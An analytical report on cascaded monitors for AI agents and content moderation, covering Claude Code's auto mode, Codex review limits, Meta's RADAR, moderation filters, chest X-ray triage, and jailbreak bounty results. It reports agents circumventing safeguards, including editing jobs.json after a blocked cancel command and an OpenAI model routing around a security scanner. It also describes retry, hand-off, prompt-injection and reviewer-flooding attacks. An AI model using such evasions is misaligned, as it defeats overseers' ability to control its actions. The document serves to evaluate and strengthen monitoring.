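
In one example, the classifier blocked the agent from using the usual command to cancel a job outside the user's request, but the edit went through when the agent removed the same job from a file called `jobs.json`. Version control is a good way to undo bad edits to source code, but if a file controls a live system, restoring the file may not restore the cancelled job.

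Ji and colleagues stress that their miss rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They wrote their requests to test the limits of the user's permission, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Their test environments also kept the records of jobs and services inside the project folder, and the agent edited these files when it couldn't find the usual command. A typical project might offer fewer such shortcuts. The result still shows that a good classifier can't stop unsafe actions that are cleared before they reach it. Even if the classifier had stopped every unsafe action it judged, 36% of the unsafe actions would have gone through.

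Unlike an ordinary false negative, the missed edits can't be fixed by retraining the classifier. Anthropic would have to send more files to the classifier, as it already does with protected files. By contrast, if too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends that users add narrow exceptions to the sandbox, such as one extra folder or one exact test command. This reduces the number of reviews, but no model will check the actions those exceptions allow.

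### Harm spread over several steps

A monitor can judge a chatbot's answer as a whole, but an agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look harmless on their own. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) gives the example of an agent that receives a destructive instruction in three parts over three turns. A monitor has to combine the parts to interpret the final command.

Suppose a coding agent stores a folder's name in a variable and several steps later deletes the folder using that variable. The deletion command alone doesn't show which folder will be deleted. By default, Claude Code blocks a forced deletion of this kind if the monitor can't see where the variable got its value. The agent can try again with the full path written out, so the monitor can check what would be deleted.

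Claude Code decides whether to allow each action separately, but it shows the monitor earlier calls as context, including those already cleared. If the agent writes a script into the project folder, no model checks the edit. When the agent later runs the script, the monitor can read that edit and judge what the script does.

When a session grows too long, Claude Code condenses the older part of the conversation. An early instruction such as "don't push" may then disappear from the record that the monitor reads, so Anthropic advises users to write a deny rule for any restriction that must hold. In a setting called Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes many tool calls, and the monitor judges the whole program once, before it runs, instead of judging each call.

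OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. In one incident, the model took a series of steps to get around a security scanner. OpenAI writes that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model, then added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring access to a limited group. IT Brief reports that the new monitor follows the direction of a session and can pause it if the model seems to be bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary.

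The model's purpose was explicit in both its comments to the user and its reasoning. Anthropic's auto mode hides both from its monitor. A monitor that sees only an agent's actions is harder to mislead with excuses, but it also misses admissions like these. Anthropic acknowledges this and describes monitoring a model's reasoning as a complement to auto mode.

Reading whole trajectories takes more compute than reading each step once. In a session of 100 equally long steps, a monitor that rereads the whole trajectory so far at each step reads 5,050 steps' worth of text instead of 100. Reusing earlier processing reduces the compute needed but doesn't eliminate it. Waiting until the session ends would take even less compute, but it would be too late to prevent any damage.

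*StepSafe* (2026) argues that existing monitors learn whether an action is unsafe but not when to step in. The labels in their training data don't mark when the risk first becomes visible, or the last step at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. If a monitor is trained on the outcomes of whole trajectories and misses the harm at step 20, the training also penalises all its earlier decisions, including the correct ones to let harmless steps run. Judging each step separately avoids this, but the many routine steps outweigh the few that matter.

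Recall by trajectory is also easier to achieve than recall by step. Suppose a harmful trajectory contains three harmful steps and the monitor has a 66% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. It will catch at least one of them 96% of the time, about the same as Codex's score on MonitoringBench. That is good enough if the harm depends on the last step, but not if the first step leaks a password and the monitor catches only the third.

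False alarms add up over a long session. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. If each block ended the session, few long tasks would finish. But the agent can continue after a block, so Anthropic estimates that a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

### Retries after a denial

Letting the agent continue after a block also gives it another chance to get a harmful action through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent that tried up to three times would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because the reason for the first block usually applies to the second attempt as well. But the agent also learns why it was blocked, which helps an honest agent find a safer method and could help a badly behaved one hide a harmful action better.

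Claude Code has limits on repeated blocks for this reason, and Codex has similar ones. According to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, Codex ends the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. An approved request resets the count of consecutive denials, so the second limit has to catch an agent that mixes harmless requests with harmful ones. Codex would let an agent continue if it were denied once in every six reviews, because it would never reach 10 denials in 50. In Claude Code, the same agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after 120 checks.

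Anthropic first had Claude Code end a run at the limit if nobody was there to answer. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This suits a long overnight task with a few false alarms, but it also means the limit no longer caps the number of attempts.

Users can overrule a denial in both products. In Codex, the user picks the denied action from a list and approves one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which receives the user's approval but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't allow users to authorise it.

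### Hand-offs between agents

A main agent often gives part of its work to helpers, which Anthropic calls subagents. Each hand-off can lose information the monitor needs. Suppose the user asks for a faster test suite, and the main agent tells a subagent to delete a shared database of test results. In the subagent's session, that instruction appears where a user's message would, so a monitor that checks only that session would treat the deletion as the user's request.

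Anthropic therefore checks a subagent's work at three points:

- Before the subagent starts, the classifier reads the task, while it can still compare it with what the user really asked for. It can block the task.
- While the subagent works, each of its actions goes through the same sequence as the main agent's. The subagent's own configuration can't loosen the rules.
- When it finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and its final report.

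The last check exists because a harmless task can go wrong halfway, for example if the subagent reads a web page with planted instructions. It is the weakest of the three. If the classifier flags a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top. By then, any harm from the subagent's actions has already happened, and the user is protected from further harm only if the main agent acts on the warning or the classifier blocks what the main agent does next.

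Agents that work side by side can also influence each other without a formal hand-off. Since version 2.1.222, the classifier has reviewed Claude's messages to other agents before Claude Code delivers them. By default, it allows ordinary messages between agents working together in the same session.

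## What happened where machines cleared cases and people judged the rest?

In Claude Code and Codex, the reviewer after the first stage is another model. In code review, content moderation and radiology, people used to review cases one by one, and software now clears some of the harmless ones. These fields differ in how much evidence the software needs to clear a case and in how people learn that a clearance was wrong.

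### Code changes that land without a human reader

At Meta, a programmer normally needs a colleague's approval before a code change can "land" (join the company's shared code). AI has made it harder for reviewers to keep up. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of changes per programmer rose by 51% in a year, with agents responsible for over 80% of the increase. The changes that people landed also doubled in size, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

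Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review; a "diff" is a code change). RADAR can land a change or pass it to a person, but it has no power to turn one down for good, so it is a clear-only first stage. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a function that nothing seems to use. The change goes through these steps:

1. Eligibility: RADAR checks where the change came from and what it touches. Open-source code and code that falls under financial-reporting law always go to a person.
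2. Risk score: a machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, which is a failure in a live product, and ranks it against other changes. With the threshold at the 50th percentile, only the safer half of changes continues.
3. Language-model review: a model reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe categories, such as removing unused code, or risky ones, such as a security hole. It has to rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher, and a single sign of risk disqualifies the change.
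4. Tests: the change has to pass automated checks with a fixed right answer.
5. Delay: the approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then lands.

A change that fails any check goes to a person, so RADAR, like the pair of cheap monitors described earlier, clears a change only when several monitors all rate it safe. For example, the language model might detect that a configuration file still calls the "unused" function, which rules about file names and authors would miss.

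The thresholds depend on who or what wrote the change. Much of the AI-written code comes from "runbooks", prompts that programmers prepare for one type of task. A runbook qualifies only if it has caused no incidents in the past 60 days, has had few changes reverted (undone after landing) or rejected, and has landed enough changes to judge by. Those with the best records get the 50th-percentile threshold and may land up to 2,000 changes a day, while other AI sources get the 20th-percentile threshold.

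Human-written changes face a default threshold at the 5th percentile. This is stricter than the threshold for agents because a runbook repeats one narrow task and has a record at that task, whereas a programmer's next change could be anything. People also get an intermediate option, in which the author of a change that passes a first set of checks can land it at once and a colleague reads it later. If the change passes a stricter second set, no colleague has to read it.

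By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. It handled up to 25,000 a day. After Meta moved the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. The median time waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it. No duration can fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that changes that people reviewed took several times as long.

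### RADAR got the safest changes

The changes that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. With so many changes, chance can't explain these differences. But the differences don't show that RADAR reviews as well as a person, because the two groups of changes differed to begin with.

Suppose that, without review, one in 100 risky changes and one in 10,000 safe changes would cause an incident. People review the risky changes and prevent half of the incidents, which leaves one in 200. A machine approves all the safe changes without reading them, and one in 10,000 causes an incident, which is a fiftieth of the rate for the changes people reviewed.

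Meta's risk score probably sorts changes well enough to produce much of this effect. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then contain 40% of the harmful changes, so a flagged change would be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. RADAR uses stricter thresholds, and its eligibility rules remove more of the risk. The score is also designed mainly to predict incidents, which may be why RADAR's changes had a much larger advantage over other changes in incident rate than in revert rate.

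Both of the paper's rates cover every change RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 it did not land. Leaving those out might make RADAR look even better, since they were probably riskier, but the comparison would still be between easy work and hard work.

The effect of the looser threshold on safety is also unclear. Moving from the 25th to the 50th percentile doubles the share of changes that can qualify, and the added quarter is by design riskier than the first. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer, but their ratios combine all 535,290 changes from before and after the move, so a rise in incidents after it might not show. They also do not give the earlier approval rate, so the gain from the new threshold is unknown.

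The RADAR paper discloses most of these limits. Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and it kept altering the eligibility rules during the rollout. Programmers sometimes fix a fault without anyone recording an incident, or revert a change only as a precaution. When several changes land close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a failure.

A footnote gives more direct evidence. Experts examined each incident and seem to have concluded, though the wording is unclear, that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This addresses the right question, but the experts were judging in hindsight and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents. A better test would send human reviewers a random share of the changes that RADAR is ready to approve, let RADAR approve the rest, and compare the incidents in the two groups. At 25,000 changes a day, Meta could collect large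 groups quickly.

Colleagues also learn the code by reviewing each other's changes, a benefit that none of these figures measure. Adams and colleagues think the loss is acceptable for now because the changes RADAR handles are unlike those people typically review, but they expect this could change as RADAR takes on more.

### Moderation filters that look for known violations

RADAR sends a change to a person unless it finds enough reason to trust the change. Two large moderation systems do roughly the opposite, letting content skip the resource-intensive review unless they find a reason for suspicion.

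*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at TikTok that puts a low-compute "router" in front of a language model that can interpret video. The router compares each new upload with a bank of videos that represent known kinds of violation, and only close matches go to the language model for judgment. In live use, the router filtered out 97.5% of traffic. Large video platforms receive hundreds of millions of uploads a day. At 200 million, the language model would judge 5 million.

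Wang and colleagues put the computation at 1.5% of that needed to run the language model on everything. That is less than the compute formula allows, because sending 2.5% of videos to the model should take at least 2.5% as much computation. Perhaps the two figures come from different measurements, or the escalated videos take less computation than average. The saving is large in either case.

In a live trial on 12 kinds of violation, automatic moderation actions rose by 41%, and precision, the share of actions that were correct, improved by 19%. TikTok therefore caught more violations than before with a smaller share of mistakes. But the trial doesn't show how many violations the router let through. The 50,000 videos in the offline test set all came from the router's output, so they test how well the language model judges the videos it receives, but not whether the other 97.5% contain violations.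 In the example above, if one in 10,000 of the skipped videos broke a rule, 19,500 violating videos would get through each day. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the router misses violations but don't estimate it.

Google's advertising business filters out an even larger share. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, started with 400 million ad images from 30 days and sent about 400,000, or 0.1%, to a language model to check for sexual content. They chose candidates by their resemblance to known violations, the advertiser's account record and, in some cases, an older model's score. They then removed duplicates and inactive ads and took a varied sample of the rest. The system copied the language model's verdict on each sampled image to near-identical images, which doubled the number labelled as violations.

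Because of this copying, some images that skipped the language model were still judged. The system labelled about twice as many images as an older model without a language model, with higher precision, and Qiao and colleagues describe this as twice the recall. The recall itself is unknown. It could have doubled from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. The system helped prevent more than 15% of the times an image ad that broke this policy would have appeared. Other checks may have stopped some of the rest, but the paper has no count of the violations that the system's first stage skipped.

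Both systems have the form that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against in 1975. They clear anything they find no grounds to refuse, including wholly new kinds of violation. Google's filter uses each round of verdicts in the next search, which helps it find more of the kinds of violation already identified. TikTok can quickly add examples of a new problem to its bank, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

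Given the volume of uploads, the platforms may have little choice but to clear videos without positive evidence that they are harmless. If TikTok's router required such evidence, it would probably escalate far more than 2.5% of uploads. Wrongly clearing a video is also less final than wrongly clearing a coding agent's output, because viewers can report the video while it is up.

Meta has a step that is closer to RADAR's. The company wrote in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it uses language models to take content out of human review queues "when we're highly confident it does not violate our policies", which gives reviewers more time for posts that are more likely to break a rule. This filter can only clear posts, and the posts it checks were already queued for some reason, so when it wrongly clears one, a post that a person was about to review stays up. Meta published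 neither the number of posts it clears this way nor the error rate.

### Why platforms also remove posts automatically

Meta also runs automatic removal, in which the only final decision the software can make is that a post is harmful. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, the software acts on a new post that matches or nearly matches a known violation, while review teams can make the final decision in less certain cases. *How We Review Content* (2020) reported that Facebook let AI decide alone where content was "highly likely to be violating".

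In most AI monitoring, as shown earlier, letting the first stage condemn outputs saves few reviews because harm is rare. A moderation queue is different because user reports and earlier filters have concentrated the violations. Suppose a queue of 1,000 posts contains 300 copies of known violations, 400 plainly harmless posts and 300 posts that need thought. If software can only clear posts, people read 600. If it can only condemn them, people read 700, and if it can do both, they read 300.

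Copies suit automatic removal particularly well. Once a person has judged the original, the machine only has to recognise it, which is much easier than judging something new, and one human decision can cover millions of posts. Removal is also more urgent than clearing, because a harmful post can gain viewers while it waits for review, but the delay doesn't affect a harmless post that stays up.

The drawback is wrongful removals. Meta estimated that it removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. It then switched off some automated systems, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal, which in effect turned some condemnations into escalations. Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half within about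 three months.

Prevalence, Meta's measure of the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content, stayed about level for most kinds of violation. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributes the second rise partly to its work on reducing mistakes. It had also decided to search less actively for minor violations in the same period, so the figures don't show the effect of the higher thresholds alone.

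Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1%, but that is a share of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram, whereas the earlier "one or two in ten" was a share of removals. The two platforms produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter. If the total is 200 billion, 0.1% is 200 million items. If Meta removed 3 million items a day in late 2024 and got 15% wrong, it made about 40 million wrongful removals a quarter. That is 0.02% of 200 billion, so the earlier error level would also be "less than 0.1%" by the new measure.

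Meta has since given machines more of both powers. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it announced a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement", with people still making decisions such as final appeals over lost accounts. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing about half of the company's content review by June.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance badly, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises their account and Meta's reply that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average across all languages can improve while results in smaller languages get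 worse. The employees' complaints concern wrongful removals, which the affected users usually notice, whereas nobody is notified when a harmful post is cleared.

### Software that signs off normal X-rays

Most screening X-rays are normal, so radiologists spend much of their time confirming that nothing is wrong. Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues tested whether software could take over that work in Moscow (*Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, 2025). Three AI products sorted 575,549 preventive chest examinations into "normal" and "not normal". The "not normal" group was for radiologists to read, and it included anything unusual, even traces of old operations and ordinary signs of age.

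The software marked 54.8% of the examinations, about 315,000, as normal. It made a clinically significant mistake in 0.05% of all examinations. It could miss something only in the examinations it cleared, and its error rate among those was 0.09%, or about one in 1,100.

In a follow-up, *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans*, Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2025) re-examined all 290 significant misses and 121 minor ones, such as healed fractures. The products missed these cases in live use even though they had been tuned to a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 100%. Of the 290 significant misses, 188 were infiltrates or consolidation, cloudy areas that can indicate pneumonia or tuberculosis, and 78 were small shadows, which can indicate a tumour.

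Many of these patients should not have been sent to the software. Of the 188 with infiltrates, 161 had symptoms of an acute respiratory illness and abnormal lung sounds. Bazhin and colleagues argue that such patients need a diagnostic examination, which would have kept them out of the automatic sorting. One was a 28-year-old with a fever and a productive cough, whose X-ray showed a shadow 103 mm across. An eligibility check like RADAR's first step could therefore have prevented more than half of the significant misses without improving how the software reads images.

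In 198 of the 290 cases, the patient's history or earlier scans contained information that might have changed the result, but the software did not have it. In nine cases, an AI product had correctly marked the same patient's infiltrate on an earlier X-ray.

Running a second AI product on the examinations cut the number of mistakes by 31.6%. If the two products' mistakes had been unrelated, a second product with a recall of even 90% would have removed 90% of them, so the products evidently make mistakes on many of the same images. Adding the second product also sends more normal X-rays to radiologists, which reduces the amount of work saved.

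*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), a smaller Danish study, tested a commercial product on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals, where abnormal X-rays are common. Three specialists had agreed that 1,100 of the X-rays were abnormal, 617 of them critically so, and that 429 were normal. The software cleared 120 normal X-rays and 10 abnormal ones, one of which was critical. Its recall for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, but one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because normal ones were scarce in the sample. It removed only 8.5% of the workload.

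The hospitals' own radiology reports had caught 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. The software's higher recall doesn't make it a better radiologist, because it also flagged 309 of the 429 normal X-rays, which a radiologist couldn't do in practice. But the cascade would lose little, since it would miss at most ten more abnormalities than radiologists alone, and fewer if the radiologists would also have missed some of those ten.

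Plesner's group then asked how much more the software could clear if it also passed minor findings of no importance. According to the RSNA, the radiologists' society whose journal published the work in 2024, this study covered 1,961 patients. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* reports results at several thresholds:

| Remarkable X-rays missed | Unremarkable X-rays cleared |
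|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.5% |
| 1% | 47.1% |
| 2% | 52.7% |

Accepting a miss rate of 1% instead of 0.1% nearly doubles the saving. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the misses but adds less than 6 percentage points to the saving, so a hospital would have little reason to do it.

Software may do more harm than radiologists even when it misses the same number of cases. When the researchers set the software to about the same recall as the radiologists' reports, it had critical misses in 2.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray*. Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists interpreting an image in light of the patient's condition. He concludes that software that issues normal reports on its own has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the standard of care.

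### One miss per thousand clearances can be good or terrible

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of such software in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. They found that the share of X-rays cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The table compares the three largest studies with the first Danish one. The reviewers calculated the case counts for the Emirates and India from published rates.

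| Study | X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal X-rays missed | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, preventive examinations | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 | 0.09% | Unknown |
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 | 0.08% | 96.2% |
| India, several sites | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 | 0.10% | 66.7% |
| Denmark, hospital patients | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 | 7.7% | 99.1% |

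In the three large studies, about one cleared X-ray in a thousand was abnormal. Despite this similar error rate, the software in the Emirates caught 96% of abnormal X-rays, while the software in India caught only two-thirds. Only 0.3% of the Indian X-rays were abnormal, so even a program that cleared all of them unread would have been wrong three times in a thousand. Readers can therefore learn very little about a monitor from its error rate among cleared cases unless they also know the base rate.

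The review reports a recall of 99.9% and a specificity of 100% for the Moscow software, which would mean it raised no false alarms. Both figures depend on counting every X-ray sent to a radiologist as truly abnormal, although the software flagged 45% of a largely healthy population. Published estimates of the share of chest X-rays that show disease range from 1% to 20%. At 1%, the 290 misses would be 5% of the diseased patients, and at 20% they would be 0.25%. Several of the reviewers also ran the Moscow trial. This overlap and the counting method are both reasons for some caution about the review's conclusion that the technology is ready for clinical use.

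What counts as normal also varies. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that a normal image for a young patient may differ from one for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. Some patients may also need more tests after a normal X-ray, such as a CT scan for a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss.

British law currently doesn't allow software to report medical images by itself, because a human has to sign the report. In the European Union, Oxipit has a CE mark, the approval needed to sell a medical device there, for software that by itself reports chest X-rays showing no abnormality.

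### How each field learns about wrong clearances

Meta's programmers mostly learn that a clearance was wrong when the change causes a problem. If a cleared change breaks a product, engineers trace the fault and revert the change, and the runbook that produced it can lose permission to land code without human review. This works for faults with obvious effects, but a change that subtly weakens security could stay in the code for much longer than the 60 days that count towards a runbook's record. Human-written changes that coworkers read after landing provide more direct evidence, since each reading tests a clearance. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the readers objected.

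Moderators can't wait for a post to cause visible damage, so platforms estimate how much harmful content remains by labelling samples of posts. Meta's prevalence figures are estimates of this kind, and they include harmful posts that no filter flagged. They also include harmful posts that a language model took out of the queue and ones still waiting for review, so Meta can't tell from a rise which stage to fix. The figures also depend on who does the labelling. The prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to changes in reviewer training and working methods. Meta is now starting to use AI in the measurement too. If the measuring model makes the same mistakes as the models that clear posts, the estimate would leave those mistakes out.

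Radiology has the most direct evidence, because experts judged the same images as the software and could count its misses. They could do this largely because these were studies; the Danish software, for instance, analyzed old X-rays and never replaced a report that a patient was waiting for. Nash and colleagues warn that hospitals normally check quality by comparing radiologists' readings, which they can't do for cleared images that no radiologist reads. They propose that radiologists keep reading a random sample of cleared images, since hospitals report only a small share of the harm that medical devices cause.

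## Can an adversary exploit the stage that clears?

People who want an AI model's help with a weapon try to get past its monitors, unlike the patients in the radiology studies, who weren't trying to fool the software. These people can also keep trying until something works. Suppose a first stage misses 2% of harmful prompts. An attacker who tries 100 unrelated wordings has an 87% chance of finding at least one that it clears. The attacker can then reuse that wording, so the first stage will miss nearly all of that attacker's later harmful prompts.

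### The easier of two ways through

An attacker only has to fool whichever stage is easier to fool, because a miss by either one lets a harmful output through. Without the first stage, the attacker would have to fool the reviewer, so putting a cheap monitor in front of an unchanged reviewer can make the system easier to attack but never harder. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that if attacks on the first stage are easier to find, even a small loss of quality on ordinary data could give an attacker a significant advantage.

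Two monitors that look equally good on ordinary data can perform differently when attacks are disguised. In Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.58% of short, undisguised attacks. But when the attacks were rewritten as stories, a clear-only cascade with that probe as its first stage would miss at least 42%, twice as many as Flash alone. A determined attacker might evade detection more often, since the rewriting was not aimed at either monitor.

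### What the first stage has in its favour

Google DeepMind chose that probe's threshold mainly to avoid false alarms, but a clear-only first stage can work with many more of them. Another probe in the same tests missed only 3.9% of the rewritten attacks, while flagging 1.9% of short ordinary prompts. Refusing those prompts would annoy many users, but sending them to a reviewer adds little work. The same probe flagged 44% of very long ordinary prompts, so it would add a lot of review work for a service whose users paste in whole code libraries.

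Anthropic also argues that the activations a probe reads are better evidence than the text. A model has to work out what a disguised question means to answer it usefully, so its activations may reveal the subject even if the words don't. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an attacker can manipulate the model's final output much more easily than its internal representations.

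In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues thought probes might prove weaker than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is already manipulating. A later probe let through about 1.4% of attacks on a fixed set, but the people who wrote those attacks had not been trying to fool the probe.

If an attacker keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold, the text classifier never runs, so it can't catch what the probe missed. Anthropic's other point, that probes and text classifiers detect different things, is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

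Disguises also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Under two disguising methods, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who gets past the monitors this way may receive wrong instructions, though the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

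### What Anthropic's paid attackers found

Anthropic red-teamed four versions of its safeguard by inviting people to attack them. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and looked for a method that would make the model answer all of them. Language models graded each answer against a checklist. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards, and a method that worked on at least six of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

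The programmes differed in size, so Anthropic compares discoveries per query. The last column below gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate, calculated from the counts and assuming that discoveries are independent.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
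| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Cascade without probes | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

If the weakest-stage argument is right, the cascade should be easier to attack than a single strong classifier. The cascade's discovery rate was almost identical to the exchange classifier's, which is encouraging, but there were only seven discoveries between them, so the cascade's true rate could be anywhere from a sixth of the exchange classifier's to ten times as high. Even the difference between the oldest and newest systems could be luck, since a result at least this favourable to the newest would occur about 15% of the time if the two were equally strong.

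The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adding a first stage, because the cascade's second stage was a newer model than the exchange classifier. If that model was harder to fool, the first stage may have cancelled out some of the improvement. A fair test would have had attackers try to fool the new second stage both with and without the first stage. The paper also doesn't report which stage each of the five successful attacks fooled, which would help answer the question.

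Anthropic changed the terms of the programme for the last two systems:

- The maximum reward rose to $35,000, and methods that answered more of the questions earned relatively more.
- Participants received test questions and the checklists used for grading.
- Queries no longer used up credits.
- Four of the eight questions were new.

Better-informed and better-paid attackers should find more weaknesses per query, but free queries encourage careless attempts, which lower that rate. The net effect is unknown. The classifiers also guarded different models, although Anthropic thinks this mattered little when comparing the first two systems.

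The cascade looks somewhat weaker than the exchange classifier when judged by time instead of queries. Attackers estimated that the cascade's vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, less than the exchange classifier's. The exchange classifier's one universal jailbreak, a method that got answers to all eight questions, took 100 hours. The oldest system had four universal jailbreaks, which took 27 hours on average.

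The only vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, out of roughly 1,736 hours of attacks. Attackers found a vulnerability faster in each of the other systems. But comparing the fastest discoveries favours a system with only one, because the fastest of 13 will usually be faster than a single discovery.

Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. But expert attackers outside the programme found some for the cascade without probes, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreaks therefore doesn't show that the system has none.

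The effort an attack takes may be a more useful measure than whether any attack succeeds. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time needed to do so rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Automation could reduce that effort again. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, an automated system at Anthropic found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours.

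### Attacks on auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode faces a different kind of attack, in which the harm lies in the agent's actions. Anthropic had Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories for two weeks. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a set that Anthropic never saw.

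On the held-out set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had missed 12% of that set before, it would now miss nearly 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks that Anthropic had studied. But the held-out attacks stayed the same after the classifier changed, whereas a real attacker would look for new weaknesses in it. The 7% also doesn't apply to ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

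Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. Without auto mode, however, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The attackers had also developed the scenarios against an older Claude model.

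The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, because more attacks got past its main model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded when Codex had full access, and 5.83% succeeded under Auto-review, so the sandbox and reviewer together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, an independent researcher reported in August 2026 attacks on auto mode that succeeded in 60 to 80% of runs, with five runs for each of three variants.

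In experiments with deliberately hostile agents, *Hierarchical Monitoring* (Hua, 2025) found that a cheap monitor followed by an expensive one gave more safety than a single monitor for the same budget. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026) found that low-cost monitors, including the paper's own, missed many harmful runs built to evade them.

### Flooding the reviewer

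An attacker can also try to make the first stage escalate too much. A reviewer with thousands of false alarms to read may overlook the one output that matters, or never reach it. The attacker needs no skill at looking innocent, because the decoys are supposed to look suspicious. Suppose an attacker submits 100,000 harmless requests and the first stage escalates the outputs. Reviewing them would cost the operator $2,000 with a model at 2 cents a case, or take a person about 1,700 hours at a minute each.

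*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a human reviewing a coding agent's actions while an attacker hides one harmful action behind a run of routine ones. The simulated reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a harmful action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

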